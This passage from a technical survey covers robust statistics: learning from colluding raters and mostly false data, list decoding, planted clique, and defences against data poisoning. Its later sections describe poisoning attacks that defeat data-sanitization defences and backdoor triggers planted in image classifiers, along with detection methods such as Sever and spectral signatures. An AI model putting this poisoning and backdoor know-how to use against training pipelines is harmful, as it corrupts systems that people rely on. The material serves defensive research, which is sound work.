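Neither number depends on n. A manager with a million workers and a million items needs to rate no more items than a manager with 100,000 of each. If there are more items than workers, each worker has to rate more items, in proportion to the number of items per worker, but the manager doesn't.

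The manager must rate about 1/(βε²) items. Estimating the average quality of a proposed selection to within ε takes about 1/ε² ratings of items in it, and only a fraction β of randomly chosen items belong to the selection. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that this number is close to the minimum when α is no larger than β.

The number of items each worker must rate is much less practical. Suppose that one worker in five is reliable, the manager wants the best fifth of the items, and ε is 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the manager rates 500 items and each worker rates 6.25 million. Steinhardt and colleagues thought that this bound could probably be improved and suggested a formula that would give about 800 here, but they didn't prove it. Their theorem shows that the work per person need not grow with the size of the project, but the bound it proves is too large to use in practice.

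### The two algorithms

The first algorithm uses the workers' ratings to estimate each worker's favourite items. If every worker had rated every item, this would be easy, because the reliable workers would have similar favourites and form a visible cluster. But in a large collection, two workers have almost certainly rated no items in common, so the algorithm can't compare them directly.

It arranges the ratings in a table with a row for each worker and a column for each item, with zeros for missing ratings. It then searches for a second table M of the same shape, whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and mark each worker's estimated favourites. Each row of M should give high values to the items that worker rated highly, subject to two limits.

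The first limit restricts how many different patterns the rows of M may contain. Reliable workers share the same favourites, so their rows should be identical. A table whose rows are all multiples of one row has rank 1, and each independent pattern adds 1 to the rank. Limiting the rank directly makes the problem hard to solve, so the algorithm limits the nuclear norm, a convex substitute for rank. This forces the algorithm to fill in each row using patterns that many workers share, rather than relying only on the few items that worker rated.

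The second limit is that each row may mark at most a fraction β of the items. This guards against spammers who give top marks to a random half of the collection. If only a tenth of the items are good, these spammers praise far more items than honest workers do, and without the limit they would have more influence on M.

Colluders can affect the reliable workers' rows only through the limit on the nuclear norm, because every other constraint applies to each row separately. The main new step in the proof bounds this effect by showing that if M fits the whole table well, it also fits the reliable workers' part well, whatever the other rows contain.

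The second algorithm scores each row of M by how highly the manager rated the items that the row marks, then averages the αn rows with the highest scores. It turns this average into a definite list by a random procedure, which it repeats until the list does nearly as well as the average on a second set of the manager's ratings. Some of the top rows may belong to colluders, but this does little harm because a row can score well only if it marks items that the manager considers good.

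Reliable workers may score more harshly or leniently than the manager, as long as they tend to prefer an item when the manager thinks it is clearly better. They can also be wrong often. If items are either good or bad and each of their ratings is correct 60 percent of the time, a good item's average rating is only 0.2 higher than a bad one's. The method still works, but the bound on the loss of quality rises to 6ε. The proof requires the reliable workers' errors to be independent.

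### Why the manager must rate something

Steinhardt and colleagues showed with a simple attack that the workers' ratings alone are not enough. Suppose again that one worker in five is reliable. The other workers form four teams of equal size, and each team shuffles the list of items. Its members then rate each item as a reliable worker would rate the item whose place it took, mistakes included. For example, if item 7 has moved to the place of item 512, they rate item 7 as a reliable worker would rate item 512.

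The manager now has five equally large and equally consistent groups of workers, each recommending a different selection. The ratings don't show which group is genuine, so an algorithm that uses only the ratings has a one-in-five chance of choosing it. More workers or more ratings per worker wouldn't help. A single team of impostors is enough to create the problem, so it can arise whenever at least half of the workers are unreliable. Davies and Gather's example of two identical clusters relies on the same symmetry.

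The manager can choose between the groups by rating a few items. The genuine group's favourites will score well, while a shuffled selection will do about as well as a random one. A few ratings are enough because at most 1/α separate groups of size αn can exist (five in this example). In 2017, the same three researchers extended both steps to other learning problems, under the names list-decodable learning (producing a short list of candidate answers) and semi-verified learning (choosing among them with a little trusted data).

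The attack also partly explains the size of the first algorithm's limit on the nuclear norm of M. The algorithm has no way yet to identify the genuine group, so M has to leave room for all 1/α groups, and the limit must be at least 1/α times what the reliable workers' rows need on their own. Steinhardt and colleagues raised the limit by a further factor of 2/ε to make their proof work, and they didn't know whether this was necessary.

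A similar difficulty arises in a companion paper to Christiano's reputation system. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) considers users who pool their experience to decide which expert to follow. If the users form 1/α clusters with unrelated tastes, even someone who knows all the clusters must find out which one they belong to. Over k decisions, this adds about √(k log(1/α)) to each user's total loss. Each user breaks the tie with their own experience, whereas the manager breaks it once for the whole project. Steinhardt and colleagues called Christiano's work the closest to theirs and thought the two problems might have a deeper theoretical connection.

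### The stated motives

Neither paper mentions AI safety. Steinhardt and colleagues wrote about crowdsourcing, students who collude to raise each other's grades in online courses, and firms that post fake reviews on Amazon and Yelp. In the conference version of his paper, Christiano (2016) wrote about online marketplaces and ride-sharing. He compared existing reputation systems, which often rely on keeping their algorithms secret, to cryptography before it had a mathematical theory. His dissertation comes slightly closer, since its abstract mentions untrusted users whose feedback helps define a learning system's objectives, but its main example is a merchant who pays for good reviews. Both were also writing about AI safety at the time, including a paper together with Dario Amodei and Chris Olah.

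One can read the crowdsourcing result as a model of AI supervision, although this interpretation isn't in the paper. Careful human judgements of an AI system's work are expensive, while ratings from hired workers or other AI systems are cheap and may be wrong in coordinated ways. On this reading, a few trusted judgements could make many untrusted ones useful.

However, two of the theorem's assumptions may fail in that setting. Copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake, so even well-meaning AI raters might not make independent errors. The theorem also assumes that the manager's ratings are correct on average, but people may be unable to judge the work of a system that knows much more than they do. Christiano later made this difficulty central to his alignment research.

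## Learning from Untrusted Data: when most of the data may be false

In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016, presented at a conference in 2017), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant extended the two steps of the crowdsourcing method, finding candidates and choosing between them, to a broad class of estimation problems. They assumed that a fraction α of the data points, possibly far less than half, are genuine, and assumed nothing about the others.

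The question was partly theoretical, since researchers often described learning from mostly false data as impossible. Charikar and colleagues also had practical reasons for studying it. The same money often buys either a small, accurate dataset or a large, unreliable one, and a secure learning system has to keep working even if an attacker controls some of its training data.

### Short lists of answers

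No algorithm can give one reliable answer when α is one half or less, because an adversary can add shifted copies of the genuine data, just as the teams of impostors imitated the reliable workers. Charikar and colleagues asked whether such copies are the only obstacle. If they are, an algorithm should still be able to narrow the answer to a few possibilities.

"Learning from Untrusted Data" calls a problem list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within a stated error of the truth. The name comes from coding theory. When a message arrives with too many errors for a decoder to identify the original, the decoder can still return a short list that includes it.

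The idea of returning a list of possible answers had entered machine learning in 2008 with *A Discriminative Framework for Clustering via Similarity Functions*, in which Balcan, Blum and Vempala studied how to group items by their similarity. In one of their examples, documents cover baseball, football, theoretical computer science and AI. Two documents have similarity 1 if they share a topic, ½ if they cover different sports or different computing topics, and 0 otherwise. If a user wants three clusters, the scores equally support merging the two sports or the two computing topics, so an algorithm can return both clusterings and let the user pick. But the lists in this work could grow exponentially with the dimension, so Charikar and colleagues considered its bounds meaningless for high-dimensional data.

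A counting argument shows why a short list can be enough in any dimension. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) present it for Gaussian data in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* and credit it to Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart. Suppose there are several candidate means, each of which could be the centre of a Gaussian cluster containing a fraction α of the points. If the candidates are far enough apart, at least half of each cluster lies closer to its own centre than to any other. Each candidate is then the closest one to at least α/2 of the data, so there can be at most 2/α candidates, or ten when α = 0.2.

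### Choosing with a few checked points

In semi-verified learning, the algorithm also receives a small set of points verified to come from the genuine distribution. Charikar and colleagues modelled this on semi-supervised learning, where a few labelled examples make a large unlabelled dataset useful.

Any list-decoding algorithm becomes a semi-verified one if the checked points can identify the right candidate on its list. To compare two candidates, project each checked point onto the line through them and note which candidate it is closer to. Suppose one candidate is accurate and the other is so far away that a point must lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, along that line, to be closer to the wrong one. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most 1/9, whatever the distribution. The chance that at least half of q checked points are closer to the wrong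 candidate is then at most (2/3)^q.

If the list has m candidates, the accurate one is compared with m − 1 others, and the chance that any distant candidate beats it is less than m(2/3)^q, which becomes small once q exceeds a few times log m. Since m is about 1/α, about log(1/α) checked points are enough, and doubling the length of the list requires only about two more points. This number doesn't depend on the dimension d, because the method measures distances only along the lines between candidates. Estimating the mean from checked points alone would take a number of points proportional to d.

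The reduction also works in reverse. If an algorithm needs q checked points, one can draw q points at random from the untrusted data and treat them as checked. All q are genuine with probability about α^q, so a small multiple of (1/α)^q such sets will probably include at least one that is all genuine. Running the algorithm on each set produces the list of answers. With α = 0.2, one set in 125 is all genuine if q is 3, but only one in ten million if q is 10, so the reverse reduction is useful only when q is very small.

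### The algorithm

Charikar and colleagues represented each data point i by a convex loss function fᵢ(w), which measures how badly an answer w fits that point. For mean estimation, the loss is the squared distance between w and the point, and other losses cover linear and logistic regression. The usual approach is to find the single w with the smallest total loss, but one adversarial function can then move w anywhere. Their algorithm avoids this problem.

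1. Give every point its own answer wᵢ. Choose the answers that minimise the total loss plus a penalty on the size of an ellipsoid, centred at the origin, that contains them all.
2. For each point, find the average of at least αn/2 of these answers that fits the point best. If this average fits much worse than the point's own answer, reduce the point's weight.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the ellipsoid is small enough.
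4. Group the answers into clusters, run the algorithm again within each cluster, and finally return one answer per cluster.

The size of the ellipsoid is its trace, the sum of its squared half-axes. An ellipsoid with a small trace can be long in only a few directions. The genuine points share a mean, but each deviates from it in its own random direction. The ellipsoid grows along one direction if all their answers move to the mean, but along thousands if each answer follows its own point's noise. Penalizing the trace therefore leads the algorithm to use only patterns that many points share, much as the nuclear norm did in the crowdsourcing method.

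False points can affect the genuine points' answers only by changing the shape of the ellipsoid. But a single point could change it a great deal, for instance if its loss were 10¹⁰⁰ times the squared distance to some distant target. Step 2 deals with such points. A genuine point has many others like it, so an average of their answers fits it nearly as well as its own answer does, whereas no average of other points' answers fits a lone point with a distant target well. A group of αn/2 or more similar false points can still pass this step, but the data can contain at most 2/α groups of that size, which limits how far they can stretch the ellipsoid.

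Step 2 also removes some weight from genuine points. Charikar and colleagues proved that as long as the ellipsoid is too large, at most a fraction α/2 of the weight removed in each round comes from genuine points. The total weight starts at n, so the genuine points lose at most αn/2, which is half their initial weight.

The algorithm needs a radius r such that the true answer lies within r of the origin. It leaves step 3 when the trace is at most 6r²/α, which is 30r² for α = 0.2. A ball of radius r in 10,000 dimensions has a trace of 10,000r², so by then the algorithm has used the untrusted data to rule out most of the original search region.

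### Where the error of σ/√α comes from

Suppose the genuine data have variance at most σ² in every direction. After step 3, the squared error in estimating the mean is of order σr/√α, so the guarantee is poor if little is known about the mean in advance. Step 4 removes the dependence on r. The answers of the genuine points now lie much closer together than r, so the algorithm can form clusters and start again within each one with a smaller radius. It forms them with padded decompositions, which are random partitions of space that rarely split a tight cluster, wherever the other points lie.

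Up to constants and logarithms, each restart replaces the radius r with √(σr/√α). With σ = 1, α = 0.2 and an initial r of 10,000, the radius falls to about 150, then 18, 6.4 and 3.8, approaching σ/√α, or about 2.24. In the full theorem, which includes an additional logarithm, the algorithm takes at least d/α points and returns a list of order 1/α candidates, one of which is within a constant times σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean. If α is at least 0.51, it can return a single answer.

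The quantity σ/√α comes from the same relation between mean and variance that the filter uses. If the average of a fraction α of the genuine points is δ away from the genuine mean, those points contribute at least αδ² to the variance, so δ can't exceed σ/√α. Chen and colleagues explain that earlier methods look for a set that shares about α²n points with the genuine set, or a fraction α of the genuine points. An overlap this small can't rule out an error of up to σ/√α. The limit is lower for Gaussian data, because the average of even the most extreme fraction α of a Gaussian is only about √(2 log(1/α)) standard deviations from the mean.

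When three quarters of the data are genuine, the algorithm's error is of order σ. The algorithm needs about d points and assumes only bounded variance, a weaker assumption than either of the April 2016 papers made. But its error doesn't shrink to zero as the genuine fraction α approaches 1, so the filter is better when little of the data is false.

The general theorem is also weak for some tasks. For one standard form of linear classification, it bounds the excess loss by a constant times 1/√α, which is more than 1 even if the constant is 1. Giving both labels equal probability on every input results in a loss of only 0.69, so the bound is uninformative.

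### An example with five clusters

Suppose 100,000 points in 10,000 dimensions form five clusters of 20,000. Each cluster is Gaussian with variance one in every direction, and the five centres lie 100 from the origin along five different axes. One cluster is genuine, so the genuine fraction α is 0.2, and an adversary made the other four. The ordinary average of all the points lies 89 from every centre, so it describes none of the clusters.

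If each answer wᵢ is at the centre of its cluster, the ellipsoid must extend 100 along five axes, which gives a trace of 5 × 100² = 50,000. If each answer equals its own data point, the loss falls to zero but the trace rises to about 100 million. The penalty rules this out, so the answers end up fairly near the five centres, and the restarts within each cluster then refine them.

The result is a list of five candidates. Ignoring its constant, the theorem's bound on the error of the best one is 3.4. In this easy case, the average of a cluster's 20,000 points is only about √(10,000/20,000) = 0.7 from the true centre. The bound is larger because it also covers cases where an adversary places false points two or three standard deviations from the genuine centre, where they are hard to separate from real ones.

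A checked point lies about 100 from the centre of its own cluster, because of noise in 10,000 directions, and about 173 from each of the other centres, so one checked point is enough to choose from the list. Reaching an error of 0.7 with checked points alone would take 20,000 of them.

The choice is harder if the candidates are close together. Suppose the five are accurate but only 4 apart. A checked point then has a 2.3 percent chance of being closer to a given wrong candidate than to the right one. A majority vote of three checked points favours the right candidate over all four rivals with a probability above 99 percent.

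### Mixtures and communities

The same method can separate a mixture of several populations. Charikar and colleagues treated one population as the genuine data and the rest as data from an adversary. The same argument applies to each population, so the list covers all of them. The centres must be at least about σ/√α apart, where α is the share of the smallest population, or σ√k for k populations of equal size. The best efficient clustering methods of the time needed about the same separation even when the data contained few or no false points. The new method may split one population into several clusters, which seems unavoidable because an adversary can place a fake cluster next to a real one.

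The method can also find communities in a network. Suppose two members of the same community are linked with probability a/n and other pairs with half that probability, while some accounts are fake and can link to anyone. Each account's row of links is one data point, and the rows for members of the same community all come from the same distribution. For k communities of equal size, the method needs a to be well above k³ log k, while the best efficient methods for networks without fake accounts needed about k². For ten communities, ignoring constants, these figures are about 2,300 and 100.

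Dropping every assumption about the rest of the data thus barely weakened the results for mixtures, and weakened those for networks fairly little. Charikar and colleagues suggested that this may be because the point at which a fast algorithm can recover a hidden structure when the rest of the data is random is also the point at which recovery becomes possible at all when the rest is adversarial.

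### Sum-of-squares methods

In November 2017, *Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares* (Kothari and Steurer, 2017) and *Better Agnostic Clustering via Relaxed Tensor Norms* (Kothari and Steinhardt, 2017) both used more information about the genuine data than its variance. The three researchers combined the papers for a conference in 2018.

Bounding higher moments gives a tighter limit. If a fraction α of the genuine points have an average at distance δ from the overall mean, they contribute at least αδ⁴ to the fourth moment in the direction of that average, which is the mean fourth power of the distance along that direction. A bounded fourth moment therefore limits δ to order 1/α^(1/4), which grows more slowly than 1/√α as α falls. Bounding sixth and higher moments improves the limit further. But finding the direction with the largest fourth moment is intractable in general,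 unlike finding the top eigenvector.

The sum-of-squares method gets around this by searching for proofs. A polynomial can never be negative if it is a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² is never negative because it equals (x − y)² + y². Computers can search for such proofs of limited degree in polynomial time by solving a semidefinite program. Kothari and Steurer assumed that the genuine data have bounded moments in every direction and that there is a short sum-of-squares proof of this. They then looked for a dataset that has such a proof and matches the observed one on all but a fraction ε of the points. Any such dataset has a mean close to the true one, for much the same reason that two large resilient sets have means close to each other.

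Searching directly for such a dataset is still too slow. But the argument that its mean must be accurate is a low-degree sum-of-squares proof, so it also applies to the solution of a relaxed problem that a computer can solve quickly. Using sixth moments, for example, gives an error of order ε^(5/6), compared with √ε using variance alone.

Kothari and Steinhardt proved that a large class of distributions, including all Gaussians, have the required short proofs. They used this to cluster k equal-sized populations with separation of order k^(1/t), using moments up to order 2t. For 10,000 populations, √k is 100, while k^(1/8) is about 3. Samuel Hopkins and Jerry Li independently obtained related results for mixtures of Gaussians. Kothari and Steinhardt's algorithm tolerates outliers as long as they are clearly fewer than the smallest population, and a list-decodable version handles overlapping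 clusters and larger numbers of outliers.

The theorem requires at least dᵗ data points, where d is the number of dimensions. With t = 8 and only 100 dimensions, this is 10¹⁶ points. The result is mainly evidence about what polynomial-time algorithms can achieve in principle.

### Faster algorithms, regression and longer lists

Other researchers made list-decoding faster. The original algorithm solves a large semidefinite program in every round. In 2020, Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri, Sidhanth Mohanty and Morris Yau reduced the running time for mean estimation to nearly linear in the size of the dataset, with an error optimal up to a constant factor. Their running time still grew with a power of 1/α. Diakonikolas and colleagues largely removed this dependence in 2021, which also let them cluster mixtures of many populations in almost linear time.

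Linear regression turned out to be much harder. The task is to find the coefficients of a linear equation when only a fraction α of the examples satisfy it, even approximately. In 2019, Sushrut Karmalkar, Adam Klivans and Pravesh Kothari gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for α below one half. For Gaussian inputs, its running time is d/α raised to a power of order 1/α⁸, and 1/α⁸ is about 390,000 when α is 0.2. In 2021, Diakonikolas and colleagues gave evidence that a large exponent is unavoidable by proving that any statistical-query algorithm needs resources of about d raised to some power of 1/α.

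The list of candidate means also has limited accuracy. No algorithm whose list has length polynomial in 1/α can guarantee an error much below √log(1/α), even for Gaussian data. Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that a longer list can reach any desired error η. The list needs e^(C·log²(1/α)/η²) candidates for some constant C, and they proved that no method can improve on this except in the constant. This length doesn't depend on the dimension, but it grows quickly as η falls. If C is 1 and α is 0.2, an error of 1 takes about 13 candidates, an error of 0.5 takes 32,000 and an error of 0.1 takes more than 10¹¹².

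The number of checked points needed depends on the logarithm of the list's length, so even a very long list needs few. On the same assumptions, an error of 0.5 takes about 40 checked points, while an estimate from checked points alone would take 40,000 in 10,000 dimensions. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues is polynomial in d for fixed α and η, but it isn't practical because the power of d grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

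Researchers have also used lists of candidates to solve other problems. In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) study how to learn a classifier from positive examples only, such as confirmed cases of a disease, with the help of data from a reference population. They show that a short list of possible reference populations is enough if one of them is suitable, and that list-decoding algorithms can supply such a list when the data are heavily corrupted. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) applies the two-step pattern to an algebraic problem, generating a list of candidates and then using fresh samples to select one.

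### The planted-clique test

Steinhardt soon tested the suggestion about computation and robustness on the planted clique problem, the best-known case in which fast algorithms seem far weaker than slow ones. In this problem, any two of n people know each other with probability one half, except for a secret group, or clique, whose members all know one another. The task is to find this planted clique. Chance alone produces cliques of up to about 2 log₂ n people, or 40 in a population of a million. An exhaustive search can find a planted clique somewhat larger than this, but the best fast algorithms need one of about √n people, or 1,000. Researchers conjecture that no fast algorithm can do much better, but they have proved this only for particular kinds of algorithm.

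The simplest fast method picks the people with the most acquaintances, which works only because nobody outside the clique has unusually many. In a harder version that Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proposed in 2001, acquaintances between clique members and outsiders are still random, but an adversary who sees them decides which outsiders know each other. The adversary can create other cliques of the same size, so an algorithm must either return a list of about n/s cliques or receive one randomly chosen member of the true clique, who serves the same purpose as a checked data point.

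Steinhardt (2017), in *Does robustness imply tractability?*, proved that no algorithm, however slow, can find cliques much smaller than √n in this version. He hid the true clique by putting each person in about √n/s equally plausible cliques. His construction starts from a square grid of points and all the lines of certain slopes, with the lines wrapping around at the edges. Every point lies on one line of each slope, and two lines meet in at most one point. He placed people at randomly chosen points and made everyone on the same line acquainted.

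Being in one clique gives a person about s/2 more acquaintances than they would have by chance. The number of acquaintances already varies by about √n/2 by chance, so a person can belong to roughly √n/s cliques without it being noticeable. Someone who knows one member of the true clique then cannot tell which of that member's cliques is the true one.

Recovery becomes possible when s is well above √(n log n). Buhai, Kothari and Steurer (2022) give a short version of the argument in *Algorithms approaching the threshold for semi-random planted clique*. Another clique of size s can share only about log n members with the planted one, because its members from outside the planted clique would all have to know every shared member by chance. An algorithm can therefore discard any clique that shares more than about log n members with another clique of size s. Any two remaining cliques share at most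 about log n people, so only about n/s of them fit into a population of n.

The threshold with an adversary therefore lies between √n and √(n log n), almost exactly where fast algorithms stop working on the random version, as the 2017 suggestion predicted. On that view, smaller cliques can be recovered only by assuming that everyone else's acquaintances are random. Steinhardt left open whether a fast algorithm could reach the threshold with the adversary present. The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues needed cliques of about n^(2/3).

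Buhai and colleagues came close in 2022 with a sum-of-squares algorithm that works for cliques of size n^(1/2+c) for any c > 0, although its running time grows rapidly as c shrinks. *Semirandom Planted Clique and the Restricted Isometry Property* (Błasiok, Buhai and colleagues, 2024) then gave a much simpler method that works for cliques of about √n log² n.

The simple method compares two people's acquaintances. Two clique members both know all s people in the clique and agree about half the time on everyone else, so their agreements exceed their disagreements by about s. A member and an outsider should show almost no excess. But the adversary can choose an outsider's acquaintances to resemble those of as many as n²/s² members, which may be the whole clique. The algorithm therefore combines the acquaintances of three people at a time. The clique contains about s³/6 groups of three, far more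 than the adversary can imitate, so most of these groups can be used to identify the clique. The algorithm tries enough random groups of three that at least one probably lies inside the clique.

In *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property*, Guruswami and Wang (2025) improved the analysis of this algorithm, reducing the required clique size to √(n log n). The table gives the clique sizes for a million people, ignoring constants.

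| People outside the clique | Method | Clique size needed | For n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Exhaustive search | 2 log₂ n | 40 |
| Random | Best fast algorithms | √n | 1,000 |
| Adversarial | Exhaustive search | √(n log n) | 3,700 |
| Adversarial | Charikar and colleagues | n^(2/3) log^(1/3) n | 24,000 |
| Adversarial | Błasiok and colleagues | √n log² n | 190,000 |
| Adversarial | Guruswami and Wang | √(n log n) | 3,700 |

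The logarithmic factors matter at realistic population sizes. The 2024 bound improves on the 2017 one only for populations above roughly 10¹⁵, while the 2025 bound improves on it even for a million people. With an adversary, fast algorithms now match the best known guarantee for exhaustive search, so the large gap between the two in the random version is absent here.

This strongly supports the suggestion for one problem, but the pattern does not hold in general. In list-decodable regression, short accurate lists exist, but the statistical-query bound indicates that finding them takes far longer than regression on clean data. The original evidence from clustering was also weaker than it looked, because it compared the new method only with the best algorithms known at the time. Kothari and Steinhardt soon showed how to cluster data with separation below √k for many distributions, although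 their method also tolerates outliers.

Even for planted clique, the match may depend on exactly what the adversary can do. Feige and Kilian's adversary could also delete acquaintances between clique members and outsiders. These deletions make the clique stand out more, and the algorithm of Buhai and colleagues tolerates them, but the simple method doesn't. Adapting it would require solving another problem that researchers believe is intractable. Błasiok and colleagues therefore suggested that fast algorithms may need larger cliques when the adversary can make these deletions.

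## From theorems to training: defences against poisoned data

The theorems on means, clusters and cliques assume well-behaved genuine data, and their constants are often too loose to predict the error on a particular dataset. An engineer who trains a spam filter on emails from strangers needs to know how much damage an attacker could do. Steinhardt and others studied this question in 2017, starting with simple classifiers and attackers who want to raise the overall error rate.

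### Certifying a defence

Researchers usually test a defence by trying known attacks on it, but a cleverer attack might still succeed. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) instead computes an upper limit on the damage any attack within a threat model could do. The attacker knows the clean training data and the defender's algorithm, and adds εn poisoned examples to n clean ones. Unlike the adversary in ε-corruption, this attacker can't delete or alter genuine examples. The defender removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results.

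The outlier removal discards examples that lie too far from the centre of their own class, either in total distance or along the line between the two classes' centres. For a spam filter, these centres are the average spam email and the average ordinary one.

To see how the bound works, take any fixed classifier θ. Whatever the attacker adds, the loss of θ on the combined data, divided by n, is at most

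(average loss on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss on any example that survives the cleaning).

Training picks the classifier with the lowest loss on the combined data, so the trained classifier can't have a higher loss on these data than θ. Every θ therefore gives a valid bound, and an algorithm searches for the θ with the lowest one. Suppose θ has an average clean loss of 0.04 and no surviving example can have a loss above 0.1. With ε = 0.3, the bound is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.07. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the error rate is also at most 7 percent. The search also produces a poisoned dataset. If that dataset does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, the bound is close to the best possible.

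The certificate assumes that the loss on new data is close to the loss on the clean training data, and that the genuine examples the defender discards have little effect on the classifier.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested the defence on two image datasets (handwritten 1s and 7s, and photographs of dogs and fish) and two text datasets (Enron emails and IMDB reviews). They first gave the defender the true class centres, which no real defender knows. They then repeated the image tests with a defender who estimated the centres from the poisoned data.

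| Dataset | Class centres | Poison added | Error without poison | Highest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s and 7s | True | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Dogs and fish | True | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| IMDB reviews | True | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| 1s and 7s | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 22% |

With true centres, the certified limits were 7 percent for the digits and 10 percent for the dogs and fish. The text datasets were much easier to attack. The IMDB reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, so an attacker has many ways to make harmful examples that the cleaning doesn't remove.

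When the defence used estimated centres, the image datasets were still certifiably safe with up to 5 percent poison added. At 30 percent, the poisoned examples moved the centres and so changed which examples the defence accepted. Steinhardt and colleagues concluded that outlier removal must be robust too, a problem that the filter solves for the mean.

Computing the bound requires the clean data, so the bound is useful for comparing defences on known datasets but can't guarantee the safety of a system whose data may already be poisoned. The bound also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also supports work on risks from advanced AI, paid for part of the research.

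### From cleaning data to filtering gradients

A year later, the same three researchers attacked five common methods of data cleaning in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). These methods judge an example by its distance from the class centres, its distance from its nearest neighbours, its training loss or its fit to the main directions of variation in the data. Adding only 3 percent poisoned data raised a linear classifier's error from 3 to 24 percent on the Enron emails and from 12 to 29 percent on the IMDB reviews. None of the older attacks they tried got past these defences, so the defences would have seemed safe to anyone who tested them only against those attacks.

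*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) presented a defence backed by a theorem. Steinhardt wrote the paper with five of the six researchers who introduced the filter in 2016. They applied the filter to gradients instead of data points. A training example's gradient describes how the loss on that example would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. Training ends when the average gradient is close to zero. As with data points, a few outliers can't shift that average far without raising the variance in some direction.

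Sever wraps around an ordinary training procedure:

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained parameters and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its component along that direction, and remove the examples with the highest scores.
5. Train again on the remaining examples and repeat.

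If the model is a single point w and the loss is half the squared distance from w to each data point, then each data point's gradient is w minus that point, so Sever does the same thing as the filter.

The theorem assumes that the genuine gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, whatever the parameters are. Under this assumption, Sever stops at parameters where the true average gradient has size at most of order σ√ε, plus a small error from the training procedure. This bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters. If the loss is convex, the bound implies that it is close to its minimum. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so its gradient can be small even when the network performs badly.

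For linear regression, the theorem also needs about d⁵/ε² examples. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on a drug-discovery dataset with 410 features and 4,084 examples. With 10 percent outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for other methods and 1.23 without outliers. The theorem doesn't explain these good results, because d⁵ alone is about 10¹³ when d is 410.

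The spam detection experiments used the attack method of Koh and colleagues on the Enron emails. With 1 percent outliers, Sever's error was at most 7.3 percent, while the worst error of each of the other methods was between 13.4 and 20.5 percent. With 3 percent outliers, Sever's error stayed below 7 percent for 42 of 48 attacks but reached 13.5 percent for one of the other six. In these six cases, the first trained model classified some outliers correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever gave them low scores. The model began to misclassify them only after Sever had removed other outliers. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4 percent in all six.

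These tests were stricter than most, because the researchers varied the settings of each attack and reported Sever's worst results. An attack designed from the start to evade Sever might still do more damage. The researchers presented Sever as suitable for neural networks too, but tested it only on linear models.

### Backdoors in a network's representations

Certified defences and Sever aim to keep overall error low, but a backdoor doesn't raise it. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used tools from robust statistics to look for backdoors in image classifiers. Jerry Li had also worked on the 2016 filter and Sever.

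They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 images from another class to one class, and put a small mark, such as a single coloured pixel, on each added image. The trained networks classified 92 to 93 percent of ordinary test images correctly, the same as a network trained on clean data. In the main tests, the networks put between 74 and 99.9 percent of marked images into the attacker's chosen class.

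A search of the raw images for a direction of unusual variance finds nothing, because changing a pixel makes little difference compared with the other variation between photographs. But a neural network converts each image into a series of internal representations, long lists of numbers computed by its successive layers. Only the mark predicts a poisoned image's label, so training amplifies the mark's effect on these representations, and in the later layers the poisoned images form a separate group.

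Tran and colleagues therefore trained a network on the poisoned data, took its representations of all the images in a class and found the direction in which they varied most. They removed the images that lay furthest out along this direction and trained a new network on the rest. In one test, adding marked cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along this direction, from 1,017 to 1,884. After removal, marked images fooled the new network at most one percentage point more often than a network trained on clean data. This held even in the worst of the main tests, where 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained.

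They also proved that the method works if the means of the clean and poisoned representations are at least √(6/ε) × σ apart, where ε is the fraction of images in the class that are poisoned and each group has variance at most σ² in every direction. For ε = 5 percent, this distance is about 11σ.

Tran and colleagues reported that methods designed to protect average accuracy, among which they counted Sever and the algorithm of Charikar and colleagues, did not reliably detect the poisoned images. A possible reason, suggested by the six difficult spam attacks, is that a network with a successful backdoor fits the poisoned images well, so their gradients are small and Sever is likely to miss them.

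The method fails when clean images vary more in some other direction than the poisoned images do in the direction that sets them apart. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that this was common. With 250 marked images in one class and no defence, the backdoor worked on 89 percent of marked test images, and the method of Tran and colleagues reduced this only to 88 percent. With 125, the method raised the success rate from 63 to 83 percent because it removed clean images instead of poisoned ones.

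Hayase and colleagues rescaled the representations so that the clean ones have the same variance in every direction, which makes the poisoned group stand out. This requires the covariance matrix of the clean representations, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. The researchers estimated this matrix with the robust algorithm that Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2017. They then scored each image by its distance from the centre, giving more weight to directions with unusually high variance.

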